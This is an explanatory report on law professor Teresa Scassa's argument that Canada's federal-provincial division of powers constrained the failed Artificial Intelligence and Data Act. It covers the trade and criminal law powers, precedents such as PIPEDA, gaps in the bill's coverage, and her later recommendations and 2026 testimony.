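# Teresa Scassa on federal and provincial power over AI in Canada

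## Canada's division of powers and the federal AI bill

Canada is a federation in which the national Parliament and the ten provincial legislatures each hold lawmaking powers that the other level cannot simply take over. Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, argues that this division keeps the federal government from regulating artificial intelligence the way a unitary state can, where one national legislature may pass laws on any subject. Her main example is the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), a bill the federal government introduced in 2022 that never became law. Its rules for companies covered AI work only when that work was part of trade across a provincial or national border. Scassa interprets that limit as the government's attempt to stay within its jurisdiction.

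Scassa holds the Canada Research Chair in Information Law and Policy. Her University of Ottawa profile lists work on privacy law, data governance, intellectual property and the regulation of AI, as well as a seat on Ontario's AI Expert Working Group. She makes her argument most fully in *Regulating AI in Canada* (2023), an article in the *Canadian Bar Review*. She has since testified on the subject before the House of Commons industry committee, where she described AIDA as a failed attempt at a single law for all sectors, according to openparliament.ca.

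Scassa writes in the article that the constitution's structural limits may "go some way to explaining" the bill's difficulties. She also faults choices that no constitutional rule forced on the government, such as drafting the bill without public consultation and making the industry minister its enforcer.

### Who may legislate on what

The split dates from the Constitution Act, 1867. Section 91 lists the subjects that belong to Parliament and section 92 those that belong to the provinces; lawyers call each item a head of power. Four of the heads in Justice Canada's *The Constitution Acts, 1867 to 1982* matter most for AI:

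- Trade and commerce, section 91(2), is federal. The words themselves have no stated limit, but the courts have read them narrowly. Administrative Law Matters' *Regulatory Authority in Canada* separates two components, trade between provinces and general trade across the whole country.
- Criminal law, section 91(27), is also federal, and lets Parliament forbid harmful conduct and punish it.
- Property and civil rights, section 92(13), is provincial. "Civil rights" here means rights in private law, such as those under a contract, and not civil liberties. The head covers most business carried on within a province.
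- Matters "of a merely local or private Nature," section 92(16), are provincial too.

The provinces have made heavy use of their power over property and civil rights. In *Canada takes on internal trade barriers* (2025), the law firm Torys lists labour and certification standards, technical standards, health and safety rules and licensing among the provincial regimes based on it. An AI regulator would use much the same tools, so the federal government cannot treat the field as unregulated.

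The 1867 constitution has no head of power for computing, and AI does not fit under any one of the existing heads. The same program for ranking people can fall under federal or provincial jurisdiction, depending on how it is used. A bank that uses it to screen borrowers is federally regulated, because banking is a federal power. A hospital that uses it to order a waiting list is under provincial jurisdiction, because section 92 gives the provinces power over hospitals. A shop that uses it to choose among job applicants is making employment contracts, which are mostly a provincial matter. If the developer copied books to train the program, copyright, a federal matter, is also involved.

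Benoît Pelletier, a constitutional lawyer and former Quebec minister of intergovernmental affairs, argued in a 2023 article for Policy Options that Parliament's general power does not give it authority over AI as a whole. That power, in section 91, lets Parliament make laws for the "Peace, Order, and good Government of Canada" on anything not given to the provinces. Pelletier argued that AI is a collection of matters the constitution already divides between Parliament and the provinces, rather than a new matter. He also rejected the related claim that AI is a matter of national concern. The Supreme Court requires such a matter to have "singleness, distinctiveness and indivisibility," and it requires proof that the provinces are unable to deal with the matter themselves. Pelletier thought AI lacked those characteristics and found it hard to see how Ottawa could show provincial inability.

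His reasoning is convincing against a law on AI in general, such as AIDA. It is less clearly decisive against a narrower law, such as one on the training of a few very large models, because a court might find that subject more single and distinct than "AI."

Pelletier's own answer was that AI has a "double aspect," meaning that both levels of government can legitimately regulate it, each under its own powers. Canadian courts have not always been comfortable with such sharing. In a 1937 dispute between Ottawa and Ontario, Lord Atkin wrote for the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, the London tribunal that was then Canada's highest court, that the Canadian ship of state kept the "watertight compartments which are an essential part of her original structure." On this view, each subject belongs to only one level of government. The Supreme Court of Canada has since moved away from that view,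 and in a 2015 case between Ottawa and Quebec it endorsed "a flexible conception of the division of powers," under which both governments may legislate for valid purposes where their fields overlap. Lawyers call this approach co-operative federalism.

The Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Division of Powers* (2019) warns against relying on the written text alone, which gives only a basic understanding of what each government can do. The newer approach allows valid federal and provincial laws to cover the same subject, but it does not add to either government's list of powers. This limit matters for Scassa's argument because a federal AI law still needs a federal head of power and can reach only as far as that head does.

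### What AIDA contained

The government introduced AIDA on 16 June 2022 as the third part of Bill C-27, whose other parts dealt with private-sector privacy. According to Scassa, AIDA surprised many people. The minister's mandate letter of December 2021 had mentioned AI only in connection with standards, international co-ordination and support for research.

AIDA's main duties fell on people and companies carrying out a "regulated activity." As Charland, Savoie and van den Berg (2022), in *Bill C-27*, set out in their summary for the Library of Parliament, that meant designing or developing an AI system, making it available for use or managing its operations, in the course of international or interprovincial trade and commerce. Processing data about human activities for such a system also counted. Anyone responsible for a system first had to work out whether it was a "high-impact system."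 If it was, they had to:

- identify, assess and mitigate the risks of harm or biased output,
- monitor whether the mitigation measures were working,
- notify the minister as soon as feasible if use of the system caused, or was likely to cause, material harm.

Anyone who put a high-impact system into use, or ran one, also had to publish a plain-language description of it, and record-keeping duties applied throughout. A company that broke these rules could be fined up to $10 million or 3 percent of its gross global revenue, whichever was greater. Separate offences, such as recklessly releasing a system that then caused someone serious harm, carried fines of up to $25 million or 5 percent of revenue, and individuals could be imprisoned.

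All of this depended on the meaning of "high-impact," which the bill left to regulations that the federal cabinet would write after the bill had passed. Cabinet would also decide how to assess whether a system was high-impact, what counted as material harm, how companies should anonymize data, who was qualified to audit them, and nearly everything about the administrative fines. Scassa called this "almost a regulatory blank cheque." She also pointed out that governments sometimes never make the regulations a law needs. Twelve years after Parliament passed its anti-spam law, the government had still not made the regulations needed for a right to sue under it.

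This vagueness, which the constitution did not require, made the jurisdictional problem harder to see, because without a definition nobody could say which provincial or federal rules AIDA would conflict with. Scassa's *Regulating AI in Canada* (2023), the slides for a talk to law librarians, lists the factors that the government said would go into the definition, including how adequately another law already regulated the risk. Cabinet might therefore have settled much of the boundary between AIDA and other regimes by regulation, after Parliament had voted.

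In November 2023 the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023) sent the committee studying the bill a set of amendments, including some on high-impact systems and general-purpose systems. Scassa said in The Logic's *Digital rights advocates say Ottawa's AI law still needs work* that amending the bill "still leaves the overall structure and approach baked into the legislation." According to the same article, the classes of system the government had in mind included tools used by police, employers, health-care providers and the courts. Most employment, most hospitals and the administration of justice within a province are provincial responsibilities, so a clearer definition would have shown how far the bill's subject matter extended into provincial jurisdiction, even with its duties confined to cross-border trade.

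The minister would enforce AIDA and could demand records, order an audit at a company's expense, and order a company to stop using a high-impact system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. The minister could delegate these powers to an Artificial Intelligence and Data Commissioner, but the commissioner would be a senior official in the minister's own department, with no security of tenure. Scassa saw a conflict in this arrangement because the department's job includes promoting the Canadian AI industry. She also noted that existing regulators had the independence the commissioner would lack.

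The House of Commons approved the bill at second reading on 24 April 2023. The record in the Parliament of Canada's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022) lists 34 committee meetings over the year from September 2023, but the committee never sent the bill back to the House. The bill died when the parliamentary session ended on 6 January 2025. Durell, Emery and colleagues (2026) report in *Canada's 'AI for All' strategy chooses flexibility over rules* that the federal AI strategy of June 2026 confirmed that the government is not reviving AIDA and plans no equivalent in the near term.

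### The three structural constraints

Part 3 of Scassa's article tries to explain why the bill took the form it did. She names three "structural constraints," meaning features of a country's legal order that affect how quickly and completely it can regulate a new technology. The first is that AI cuts across every sector of the economy, including sectors that already have regulators. The second is that the constitution divides lawmaking power between the federal and provincial governments. The third is that Canada usually writes separate laws for the public and private sectors.

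Scassa does not rank the public/private split as the most significant of the three, and it is partly a matter of custom. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation covers governments and companies in one law. Canada has separate federal privacy laws for the two, and when Scassa wrote, different ministers were responsible for them. AI policy was being divided in the same way. A Treasury Board directive governs automated decisions in federal departments, while AIDA exempted those departments. Parliament could have covered both sectors in one statute. Quebec did something close to that in its 2021 privacy reform, which amended its public-sector and private-sector laws together and gave them shared definitions. But Parliament could not have brought provincial governments' own use of AI into the scheme, so for them the split has a constitutional cause.

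The article gives more space to the cross-sector problem. When AIDA appeared, several federal bodies were already working on AI within their own mandates. Health Canada was setting up a regulatory sandbox for advanced therapies, a supervised space for trying out new products. Transport Canada was considering how to build safety and security into its rules for automated vehicles, and the Competition Bureau was studying the use of algorithms in anti-competitive conduct. Scassa thinks the wish not to interfere with such efforts "undoubtedly shaped" AIDA's structure. She infers this from the text of the bill and cites no drafting record, but it would help explain why the government kept the bill so general.

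The overlap in privacy led the drafters of Bill C-27 to divide the subject between two statutes. The bill left personal information with the Privacy Commissioner and expressly excluded anonymized information from the new privacy statute. AIDA imposed duties, overseen by the minister, on those who used anonymized data for AI. Scassa expected gaps and confusion because AIDA did not define anonymized data and would not have applied to many of the organizations that handle it.

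AIDA and the Canadian Human Rights Act would have covered the same discriminatory conduct at different times. AIDA defined "biased output" using the Human Rights Act's prohibited grounds of discrimination. Its duties would have applied before anyone was harmed (ex ante), whereas the Human Rights Act works mainly through complaints afterwards (ex post). Scassa suggested that the government could instead have given the Canadian Human Rights Commission, which already had the expertise, a more active role in preventing algorithmic bias. She also doubted that ex ante and ex post regulation could be cleanly separated, because data protection law already does a good deal to prevent harm.

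Most of the regulators in these examples are federal, so federalism does not cause the overlaps between them. A unitary state would have them too, and Scassa cites research that found similar overlaps in EU law. The division of powers makes the problem larger because privacy and human rights also have provincial regulators with their own statutes. AIDA's drafters plainly knew this, since clause 26 would have let the minister pass information to the federal privacy, human rights, competition and broadcasting authorities, and to their provincial counterparts, if there were reasonable grounds to believe that a company had broken or was likely to break another federal or provincial law.

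Suppose an Ontario company sells a hiring tool to a retailer in British Columbia, and the tool gives older applicants lower scores. If the tool was high-impact, AIDA would have required the Ontario company to identify and reduce that bias, because the sale crossed a provincial border. A rejected applicant who wanted a remedy from the retailer would have gone to British Columbia's human rights tribunal, under the province's human rights code.

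## How the bill relied on the trade and commerce power

### The precedent of PIPEDA

Parliament had faced the same jurisdictional problem when it legislated on privacy. The Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA) has been the federal privacy law for business since 2001. It was still in force in June 2026, according to privacylawyer.ca (2026), although a new bill, C-36, would replace its privacy provisions. A shop's use of customer data is ordinarily a matter of property and civil rights, which falls under provincial jurisdiction. Parliament therefore limited PIPEDA to information that an organization collects, uses or discloses in the course of "commercial activity," which allowed the government to defend the law as a regulation of trade across the country. Scassa uses PIPEDA as her main precedent for AIDA.

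The limit did not end the doubts about PIPEDA. In December 2003 the Quebec government announced that it would ask the Quebec Court of Appeal whether the law was constitutional, but it later abandoned the case.

The next challenge came from the insurer State Farm. After a car accident in New Brunswick in 2005, it hired investigators to film Gerald Gaudet, who was suing the driver it insured. Gaudet asked for the recordings under PIPEDA, and when State Farm refused, he complained to the Privacy Commissioner. State Farm argued that PIPEDA did not cover the surveillance, and that if it did, Parliament had no power to apply it to businesses that the provinces regulate. In *State Farm Challenges Constitutionality of Canadian Privacy Law*, the law professor Michael Geist (2010) warned that a win on the constitutional point would free thousands of businesses from PIPEDA. State Farm won, but in *State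 Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Privacy Commissioner of Canada* (2010) the Federal Court held only that PIPEDA does not apply to evidence an insurer collects to defend a policyholder in a lawsuit. Geist reported afterwards that the judge did not address the constitutional arguments. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules on Scope of Commercial Activity Under PIPEDA* noted that this left PIPEDA's validity for business within a province unsettled.

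By 2022 some lawyers thought the risk had decreased. In *The Constitutional Validity of Bill C-11, the Digital Charter Implementation Act*, Addario and Secter (2022) advised the Privacy Commissioner that a court would uphold an earlier bill to replace PIPEDA, partly because the digital economy had become so widespread.

They could point to a recent ruling on anti-spam law. In *3510395 Canada Inc. v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2020), a small company that sold training courses contested a $200,000 penalty for promotional emails it had sent to people in Quebec. The Federal Court of Appeal upheld the federal rules on commercial email as a regulation of general trade, and in March 2021 the Supreme Court of Canada (2021) declined to hear an appeal.

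The Supreme Court was much more divided in another 2020 decision, on the Genetic Non-Discrimination Act, which made it a crime to demand a genetic test as a condition of a contract or service. Five judges upheld the Act as criminal law, while four thought it was really about contracts, such as those for insurance and employment, and so fell under provincial authority. Scassa cites the split as a sign of how hard it is to find a basis for federal authority when a technology creates new risks.

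### Clause 4 and the definition of a regulated activity

Clause 4 gave AIDA two purposes. One was "to regulate international and interprovincial trade and commerce in artificial intelligence systems" by setting common requirements for their design, development and use. The other was to prohibit conduct that might seriously harm individuals or damage their interests. Scassa reads the trade wording as jurisdictional caution, and she sees the same caution in the name of the privacy statute in Bill C-27, the *Consumer* Privacy Protection Act.

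A purpose clause guides interpretation, but the operative limit was in clause 5. Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice (2023), in *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27*, reproduce the text, and McCarthy Tétrault's *The Dawn of AI Law* quotes the same definition of "regulated activity" from the bill's first version. To decide whether AIDA applied, a company would have had to work through these steps:

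1. Was it doing one of the listed kinds of work on an AI system or its data?
2. Was it doing that work in the course of international or interprovincial trade and commerce?
3. If so, was it a "person responsible" for the system? Clause 5 repeated the trade requirement in defining this term.
4. Was the system high-impact?

A company that answered no at the second step would not have reached the fourth, so AIDA's risk-management duties would not have applied to it, however dangerous its system was.

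The bill did not explain when work was "in the course of" trade. Companies design software long before they sell it, and some of it never reaches a customer. In November 2023, the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry proposed amendments that would have dropped the term "regulated activity". The duties would instead have applied to systems and models made available in cross-border trade, and to the operation of systems used in that trade. The minister explained that companies would then not have to demonstrate compliance during research and development.

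The same amendments could have affected developers who worked in only one province. A company that sold a high-impact system across a border would have had to ensure that any machine-learning model in it met AIDA's standards, even if nobody had put that model on the market separately. A local developer who supplied the model might then have had to meet federal standards to keep that company as a customer.

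### The appeal to criminal law

The second purpose in clause 4, preventing serious harm, sounds like criminal law. Relying on the criminal law power would have helped the government, because that power applies whether or not anything crosses a border.

Scassa finds the appeal to criminal law circular. The offences she has in mind punished companies for failing to meet the duties attached to a regulated activity, and an activity was regulated only if it took place in the course of cross-border trade. A prosecutor would therefore have had to prove the trade connection first, so the criminal law power would not have extended the bill's reach. This is why she calls the trade and commerce power the bill's "backbone".

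Her argument works for Part 1 of AIDA, which contained the risk-management duties and the penalties for breaching them. It works less well for Part 2, which contained separate offences, such as recklessly releasing a harmful system. The definition of regulated activity applied only in Part 1, and the Part 2 offences had no trade requirement, so a purely local developer could have committed them. But those offences dealt with extreme conduct, and nearly all of the routine regulation was in Part 1 and depended on trade.

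Macnab (2023) reported in *Anchoring AI legislation in criminal law puts it in a ‘precarious position’* that researchers at the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute worried instead that the criminal law power might not support a statute that left so much to regulations and official discretion. Isaac Gazendam, a lawyer at the institute, thought a challenge to AIDA's use of criminal law was more likely than a challenge to its use of the trade power.

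### Which companies AIDA would have covered

Scassa points out that AIDA resembled PIPEDA but treated commercial activity within a province differently. PIPEDA applies to that activity by default, unless the province has passed a privacy law that qualifies as "substantially similar," as Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia have done. AIDA would not have applied to companies that did business only within one province, even if that province had no AI law of its own.

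The two laws also used different triggers. PIPEDA applies when an individual's data passes to an organization in the course of commercial activity. AIDA's duties began at the design stage, when there might be no customer and no such exchange to examine. Scassa concludes that coverage would have depended on the organization and the nature of its business. She writes that AIDA would presumably have applied to an organization's AI activities in Canada if it was a for-profit entity and had customers in Canada outside the province or country where it had its headquarters.

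If a Quebec company sold a high-impact hiring tool in Ontario, the answer to both of Scassa's questions would be yes. AIDA would have applied, and the company would also have had to follow Quebec's own rules on anonymizing data. It is less clear whether AIDA would have covered a second tool that the company sold only in Quebec. Scassa's questions are about the organization, which suggests that AIDA would have covered both tools. But the bill's definition was about activities, and a court could have read it as excluding a product that never left the province. Scassa's discussion of a Quebec company also allows that reading, since she says that AIDA's anonymization rules would apply if the company's "products, services or activities crossed provincial boundaries."

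A Nova Scotia company with only local customers fails the second question, so Part 1 would not have applied to it until it made a sale in, say, New Brunswick. Neither the bill nor Scassa's test makes clear whether the company would then have had to account for design work it finished before that sale.

AIDA would have applied to a foreign vendor once its high-impact system reached Canadian customers. Scassa notes that this might happen long after the system was designed, so the vendor could have had to answer for choices it made before it did any business in Canada.

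Scassa's question about profit is probably too strict a test. The definition in clause 5 did not mention profit, and a non-profit institute that sold software licences across the country would arguably have been engaged in interprovincial trade.

AIDA might have reached further than PIPEDA in one respect. Its duties fell mainly on suppliers, so they could have covered a system that a company sold to a charity, a political party or a provincial agency, even though the buyer was not engaged in commerce.

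### Whether the bill would have survived in court

No court ever ruled on AIDA. Scassa's article does not apply the case law to the bill, so the assessment here is this report's own.

The courts have divided the trade and commerce power into two branches since 1881, when the Privy Council decided a case about fire insurance. Lord (2019) explains in *Parliament's General Trade and Commerce Power* that the judges rejected a literal reading of "trade and commerce" because it would have left the provinces with little control over property and civil rights. The interprovincial branch covers trade across provincial and national borders. The general branch covers trade as a whole, and a law based on it can govern some business inside a province.

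AIDA's wording follows the interprovincial branch, but Scassa writes in her article that, by focusing on international and interprovincial trade, the government "asserts its general trade and commerce jurisdiction." On a panel in 2023, she instead said the bill depended on Parliament's power over trade across provincial and national borders, which she called "limited" and expected to cause trouble, according to National Magazine's *Canada mustn’t rush into legislating AI*. Her panel remark fits the text better, and the Schwartz Reisman researchers read the bill the same way. If the government had been confident in the general branch, it could have regulated AI companies within each province, as PIPEDA does for privacy, instead of confining Part 1 to cross-border trade.

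#### The interprovincial branch

Two Supreme Court cases described by Administrative Law Matters show how far this branch extends. In *Caloil* (1971), the court upheld a federal ban on selling imported oil in part of the country. The ban affected sales within a province, but it was integral to a policy on imports. In *Dominion Stores* (1980), the court ruled five to four against a federal law that set national grades for farm products such as apples, because the law reached into local sales.

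AIDA would have been fairly safe if it applied only to systems that crossed a border. The government could have argued, as in *Caloil*, that it had to regulate design to regulate trade in the finished product. Its case would have been weaker if AIDA covered everything a company did with AI because some of its customers lived outside the province. The Quebec company's second tool, which it sold only in Quebec, looks much like the apples in *Dominion Stores*.

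#### The general branch

For the general branch, courts use the test from *General Motors v. City National Leasing*, a 1989 case in which the Supreme Court upheld federal competition law. It has five factors:

1. The law is part of a general regulatory scheme.
2. A regulatory agency continuously oversees the scheme.
3. The law is concerned with trade as a whole and not with one industry.
4. The provinces, alone or together, would be constitutionally unable to pass it.
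5. Leaving out a province would jeopardize the scheme elsewhere in the country.

The list is not exhaustive, and a law can fail one factor and still be valid.

Two Supreme Court opinions on securities law show the limits of the trade and commerce power. In 2010 the federal government asked the court whether Parliament could create a single national securities regulator. The Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Reference re Securities Act (2011)* recounts that the judges unanimously found the proposed act beyond Parliament's power. They accepted that the stability of capital markets was a national matter, but the act also regulated day-to-day securities trading, which the provinces had long done. Lee (2012), in *The General Trade and Commerce Power after the Securities Reference*, argued that the act failed because of its comprehensive scope and the way it stated its objectives, and that Parliament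 could still pass national securities legislation. The court's 2018 opinion supported his view. It approved a draft law that dealt only with systemic risks, meaning those that could damage the whole Canadian economy, and left everyday trading to the provinces.

AIDA would probably have satisfied the first two factors. It would have set up a regulatory scheme under a minister and a commissioner, and Lord cites scholars who think these factors are too easy to meet. Scassa's complaint that the commissioner lacked independence is a serious objection to the policy, but it would probably not have decided the constitutional question.

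The third factor, whether the law concerns trade as a whole, is more difficult. AI is used in every industry, and in the anti-spam case the Federal Court of Appeal reasoned that electronic commerce extends across the whole economy, so a law protecting it concerns trade as a whole. But the anti-spam rules had an economic aim and regulated one narrow aspect of commercial messages, while AIDA was largely about discrimination and physical, psychological and economic harm. A court identifies a law's main purpose and effects, its "pith and substance," before applying the five factors, and it might have found that AIDA's real subject was protecting people from harmful decisions at work or in health care, where much of the authority is provincial.

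The federal government could have defended the bill with an argument like the one it made in the State Farm case, where it said that PIPEDA protected consumer confidence and therefore the national marketplace. The preamble to Bill C-27 similarly linked trust to the growth of the digital economy. The argument is plausible, but it could justify federal regulation of almost anything that worries consumers, and a court would have wanted some limit on it.

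On the fourth factor, a province can regulate AI within its borders, and several provinces could agree to pass matching laws. But the Supreme Court said in 2018 that any province might refuse to join such an arrangement or later withdraw. That risk is a good reason for federal rules when a failure in one province would hurt the others, as it might with a general-purpose model used across the country, but a poor reason for federal rules on a biased scheduling tool in one hospital, which the province can deal with itself.

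The fifth factor raises much the same issue. The judges in the anti-spam case pointed out that spammers could move their servers to the province with the weakest rules. AI developers could relocate too, but the province where a customer used the system could still regulate that use.

AIDA would have been vulnerable under the general branch. It was less intrusive than the securities act that the court rejected in 2011, since it did not regulate every aspect of an industry, but its subject matter was broader than the systemic risks in the 2018 draft. A statute limited to general-purpose models would have had a better chance. AIDA was safer under the interprovincial branch, where its narrow scope was an advantage.

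#### Pelletier and Fraser

Benoît Pelletier, by contrast, concluded in his Policy Options article that AIDA, with the limits the government had placed on it, was a valid use of the federal powers over trade and criminal law. He also called it "very timid" and said it left the provinces all the space they needed to lead.

David Fraser, a privacy lawyer who had represented State Farm against the Privacy Commissioner, was more sceptical. According to openparliament.ca, he told the House of Commons committee that Parliament has very little jurisdiction over a computer science researcher at the University of Toronto, and generally none over a small Nova Scotia or British Columbia company that decides to use AI. After the bill died, his firm, McInnes Cooper (2025), wrote that reciting the words of the trade power in a statute "doesn't make it so" and that AIDA had been "arguably exposed to constitutional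 challenge."

The firm cited the Supreme Court's 2023 opinion on the Impact Assessment Act, a federal law on the review of major projects such as mines and highways. A majority found the main part of that law unconstitutional because it let the federal government decide on projects as a whole instead of focusing on their effects in areas of federal jurisdiction.

Fraser's examples are better evidence of AIDA's narrow scope than of its invalidity. A professor doing basic research and a company with only local customers are not normally engaged in cross-border trade, so Part 1 would not have applied to them, and Pelletier could have accepted both examples without changing his mind. The Impact Assessment Act is a more worrying precedent for research inside a company that sells nationally. If that research counted as "in the course of" trade, AIDA would have regulated work done entirely in one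 province because the employer had customers in another. The minister's amendments would have removed most of this problem by regulating a system only once it was on the market or in use.

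## What the bill left to the provinces and Scassa's case for co-operation

Even if the courts had upheld every clause of AIDA, the bill would have left much of the AI in Canada without federal rules. Scassa's article describes gaps in its coverage of local businesses, provincial governments, federal institutions, and the defence and intelligence agencies. The constitution largely explains why the bill left out local businesses and provincial governments, but it did not require the federal government to leave out its own departments or the security agencies.

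### The gaps and their causes

Part 1's trade requirement excluded AI work done wholly within one province. The government could have relied on the general branch of the trade power to cover local commerce, though the bill's claim to that branch was weaker. It could also have covered local businesses in Yukon, the Northwest Territories and Nunavut, because the territories get their lawmaking powers from Parliament. Scassa concludes that every province and territory would have needed its own framework for local AI work.

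The constitutional limit is clearer for provincial governments. Scassa writes that a federal law cannot regulate those governments or their in-house activities, so a provincial health ministry that built its own program for ranking surgical patients would have had no duties under AIDA. The drafters may have thought the bill could still apply to some provincial bodies. One of the exclusions listed in Mondaq's *Primer on AI Regulation in Canada* let cabinet exempt a person responsible for a "federal or provincial department or agency." Cabinet would not have needed that power over provincial agencies if AIDA could never have applied to them. The bill might have applied, for example, to an agency that sold software to other provinces.

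The exclusion of federal institutions was a choice, because Parliament can regulate them without relying on the trade power. Clause 3(1) exempted every "government institution" under the Privacy Act, the law on how federal bodies handle personal information. *Re: Bill C-27* (2024), a submission on the bill, quotes the definition, which includes Crown corporations (companies the federal government owns) as well as departments. McInnes Cooper called the exclusion "dangerous" because people do not choose to deal with their government as they choose to deal with a business.

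Clause 3(2) went further by excluding any product, service or activity, whatever its purpose, under the direction or control of the Minister of National Defence, the Canadian Security Intelligence Service or the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's signals intelligence agency. Scassa objects that this would have exempted ordinary software for recruiting and managing employees. She notes that the defence department drew news coverage in 2020 when it contracted for an AI application to help with hiring. The EU's proposed AI Act, by contrast, exempted only systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes. Parliament could have copied that wording without constitutional difficulty, because defence is a federal power.

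### The Directive on Automated Decision-Making

The government's best defence of clause 3(1) was that federal departments had their own rules. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that manages the public service, has had a policy on automated decisions since 2019. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to any system that makes, or helps an official make, an administrative decision affecting someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The system need not use AI; under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a set of fixed rules can count if it replaces an official's judgment. About 97 institutions are subject to the directive, according to the guide.

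Before using a system, a department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system at one of four levels, from Level I (little or no impact, usually reversible) to Level IV (very high impact, often permanent). Under the rules as amended in April 2023, a system may make Level I and II decisions without direct human involvement, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. The Treasury Board must approve any Level IV system. Departments also have to test for bias, explain decisions and tell people how to challenge them. Above Level I, they must have experts review the system and notify the public that they are using it.

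Those amendments made Scassa's point about hiring tools partly out of date. Her article cites an earlier version of the directive, and the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) extended it to internal services such as hiring and performance management. The directive applies to National Defence, and the guide gives AI résumé screening as an example of a covered use. A tool that screens applicants for the department's civilian jobs would therefore need an impact assessment. The directive does not apply to the Canadian Armed Forces, which are not legally a department. It also excludes national security systems, although the guide encourages departments to follow as many of the requirements as they safely can.

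AIDA would have excluded Crown corporations as government institutions, and the directive applies to them only if they agree to adopt it. The same was true of the Canada Revenue Agency, which decides the taxes of millions of people.

The directive is also weaker than a statute. The Treasury Board decides what happens to a department that breaks the rules, and the directive provides for no outside regulator. Ashley Casovan, who worked on it, told MPs that the directive should become an act, according to openparliament.ca. She also wanted its requirements to match AIDA's and thought national security systems needed additional provisions. Parliament could have made all of these changes without asking the provinces.

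### How far the supplier duties reached

AIDA would still have had some effect on AI in government, because it placed most of its duties on suppliers. PIPEDA has generally not covered a political party that collects data on voters, but AIDA would presumably have regulated the company that sold the party its software. Scassa finds it odd that AIDA might have been broader than PIPEDA in this way.

A Toronto company might sell the same high-impact hiring tool across the country. If British Columbia's health ministry bought it, the company would have had to assess and reduce the risk of bias, but the ministry would have had no duties under AIDA. If the federal fisheries department bought it, the company would have had the same duties, and the department would have followed the directive. If National Defence bought it, clause 3(2) would have exempted the tool from AIDA once it was under the minister's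 control, so the company would have had no duties for it either. Scassa confirmed that reading in 2026, when she told MPs that the bill did not apply to suppliers of AI systems to the defence and security establishment.

Duties on suppliers only partly replace duties on users. A ministry could feed poor local data into a well-tested tool, or use the tool's scores for a purpose the supplier never tested. Part 1 would probably not have covered a supplier whose only customer was its own provincial government, however many people the system affected.

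### Two sets of anonymization rules

Scassa gives the example of a Quebec developer that sells high-impact systems in other provinces, which would have had two sets of rules to follow. Suppose it trains a hiring tool on old job applications after removing everything that identifies the applicants. Law 25, Quebec's 2021 privacy reform, provides for standards on anonymizing personal information. AIDA would have added federal regulations on anonymization, under clause 6, and a duty to keep records of how the company managed the data.

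Nobody can say how much the two standards would have differed, because cabinet never wrote the federal one. If one had been stricter, the company could have satisfied both by following it. If they had required different tests or paperwork, the company would have had to do both. If complying with both had been impossible, the federal rule would have prevailed, since valid federal law overrides conflicting provincial law. Bill C-27 also lacked a single federal definition of anonymization, since only its privacy statute defined the term, in what Scassa calls "absolute" terms.

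The constitution allowed this duplication but did not require it. Ottawa could have treated compliance with Quebec's standard as compliance with its own, or the two governments could have written a joint standard.

### What Scassa recommended in 2023

Scassa recommends in her article that the government scrap AIDA and start again with a proper consultation. She points to PIPEDA as a better example. Parliament built that law around a privacy code from the Canadian Standards Association, which had already consulted many of the groups affected. In October 2023 she told The Logic that there was "no prize" for being the first country to regulate AI, and she called for a "broad national conversation."

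She also wanted the federal and provincial governments to work together on norms and standards for industry. This avoids the constitutional problem, because the federal government can bring people together and publish voluntary standards on a subject without having jurisdiction over it. Scassa points to the United States, where the National Institute of Standards and Technology published a detailed voluntary framework for managing AI risks. She suggests that American federalism may help explain the choice of a voluntary framework.

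Scassa acknowledges that standards bodies have their own problems. It is not clear to her that civil society or the wider public is represented in them, and she notes that large private companies dominate the membership of Canada's Digital Governance Council, which develops technology standards.

For enforcement, Scassa would give the federal competition, privacy and human rights regulators more money and new powers, so that they could act before harm occurs as well as after. Regulators in transport, health and finance might also need more authority. She asked the government to consider having a new or existing independent agency oversee a scheme like AIDA's. That would have answered her objection to the minister's role, but the agency would have had no more jurisdiction than the minister.

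### Her testimony in 2026

Scassa appeared before the House industry committee on 9 March 2026, more than a year after AIDA died. She said it seemed clear from the signals that the government would not revive the bill (House of Commons of Canada, 2026). She only briefly mentioned that it was limited to cross-border trade. She also criticized the minister's proposed high-impact categories for covering mainly uses such as hiring and biometrics, although industrial and manufacturing systems can also carry serious risks.

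Scassa's main point was that Canada already has considerable AI regulation, scattered across sectors and often issued as guidance. She cited a KPMG survey in which 92 percent of Canadians believed the country had none.

Scassa thought this arrangement needed more oversight, because many of the measures are voluntary. Some might have to become compulsory, and existing regulators might need new legal powers and more resources to enforce them. The rules are also hard to find, which she said undermines public trust and burdens small companies. She proposed a national coordinating body to make the rules more coherent and visible and to promote federal-provincial harmonization. It could also serve as an ombuds office, where people could raise concerns about AI in government or business. She also wanted a road map showing which laws needed reform.

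Gabriel Ste-Marie, a committee member, asked whether the government should restart its consultation on the new AI strategy. Scassa said the strategy should go ahead because there was some urgency, but that consultation should continue. She supported creating a special committee on AI. When another member asked whether regulation scares off investment, she said it can help innovators know how to act, but added that "there are some innovations we really need to get in the way of."

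As in 2023, she wanted to work through existing regulators, co-operate with the provinces and consult the public. But she was no longer asking the government to stop and consult first, probably because there was no longer a bill. The new body she proposed would coordinate other regulators, whereas the independent agency in her article would have overseen an AI statute. She did not explain how an ombuds office would handle a complaint about, say, a provincial hospital. A federal office could pass the complaint on, but it would need the province's agreement to investigate.

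The federal strategy of June 2026 was closer to Scassa's approach than to a single statute. BLG's *Canada’s new AI for All strategy* (2026) describes it as "a distributed governance model." Lawyers interviewed for Mach's *Artificial Intelligence and Data Act replacement unlikely under new national AI strategy* (2026) expected safeguards to come through several laws.

### The alternatives to co-operation

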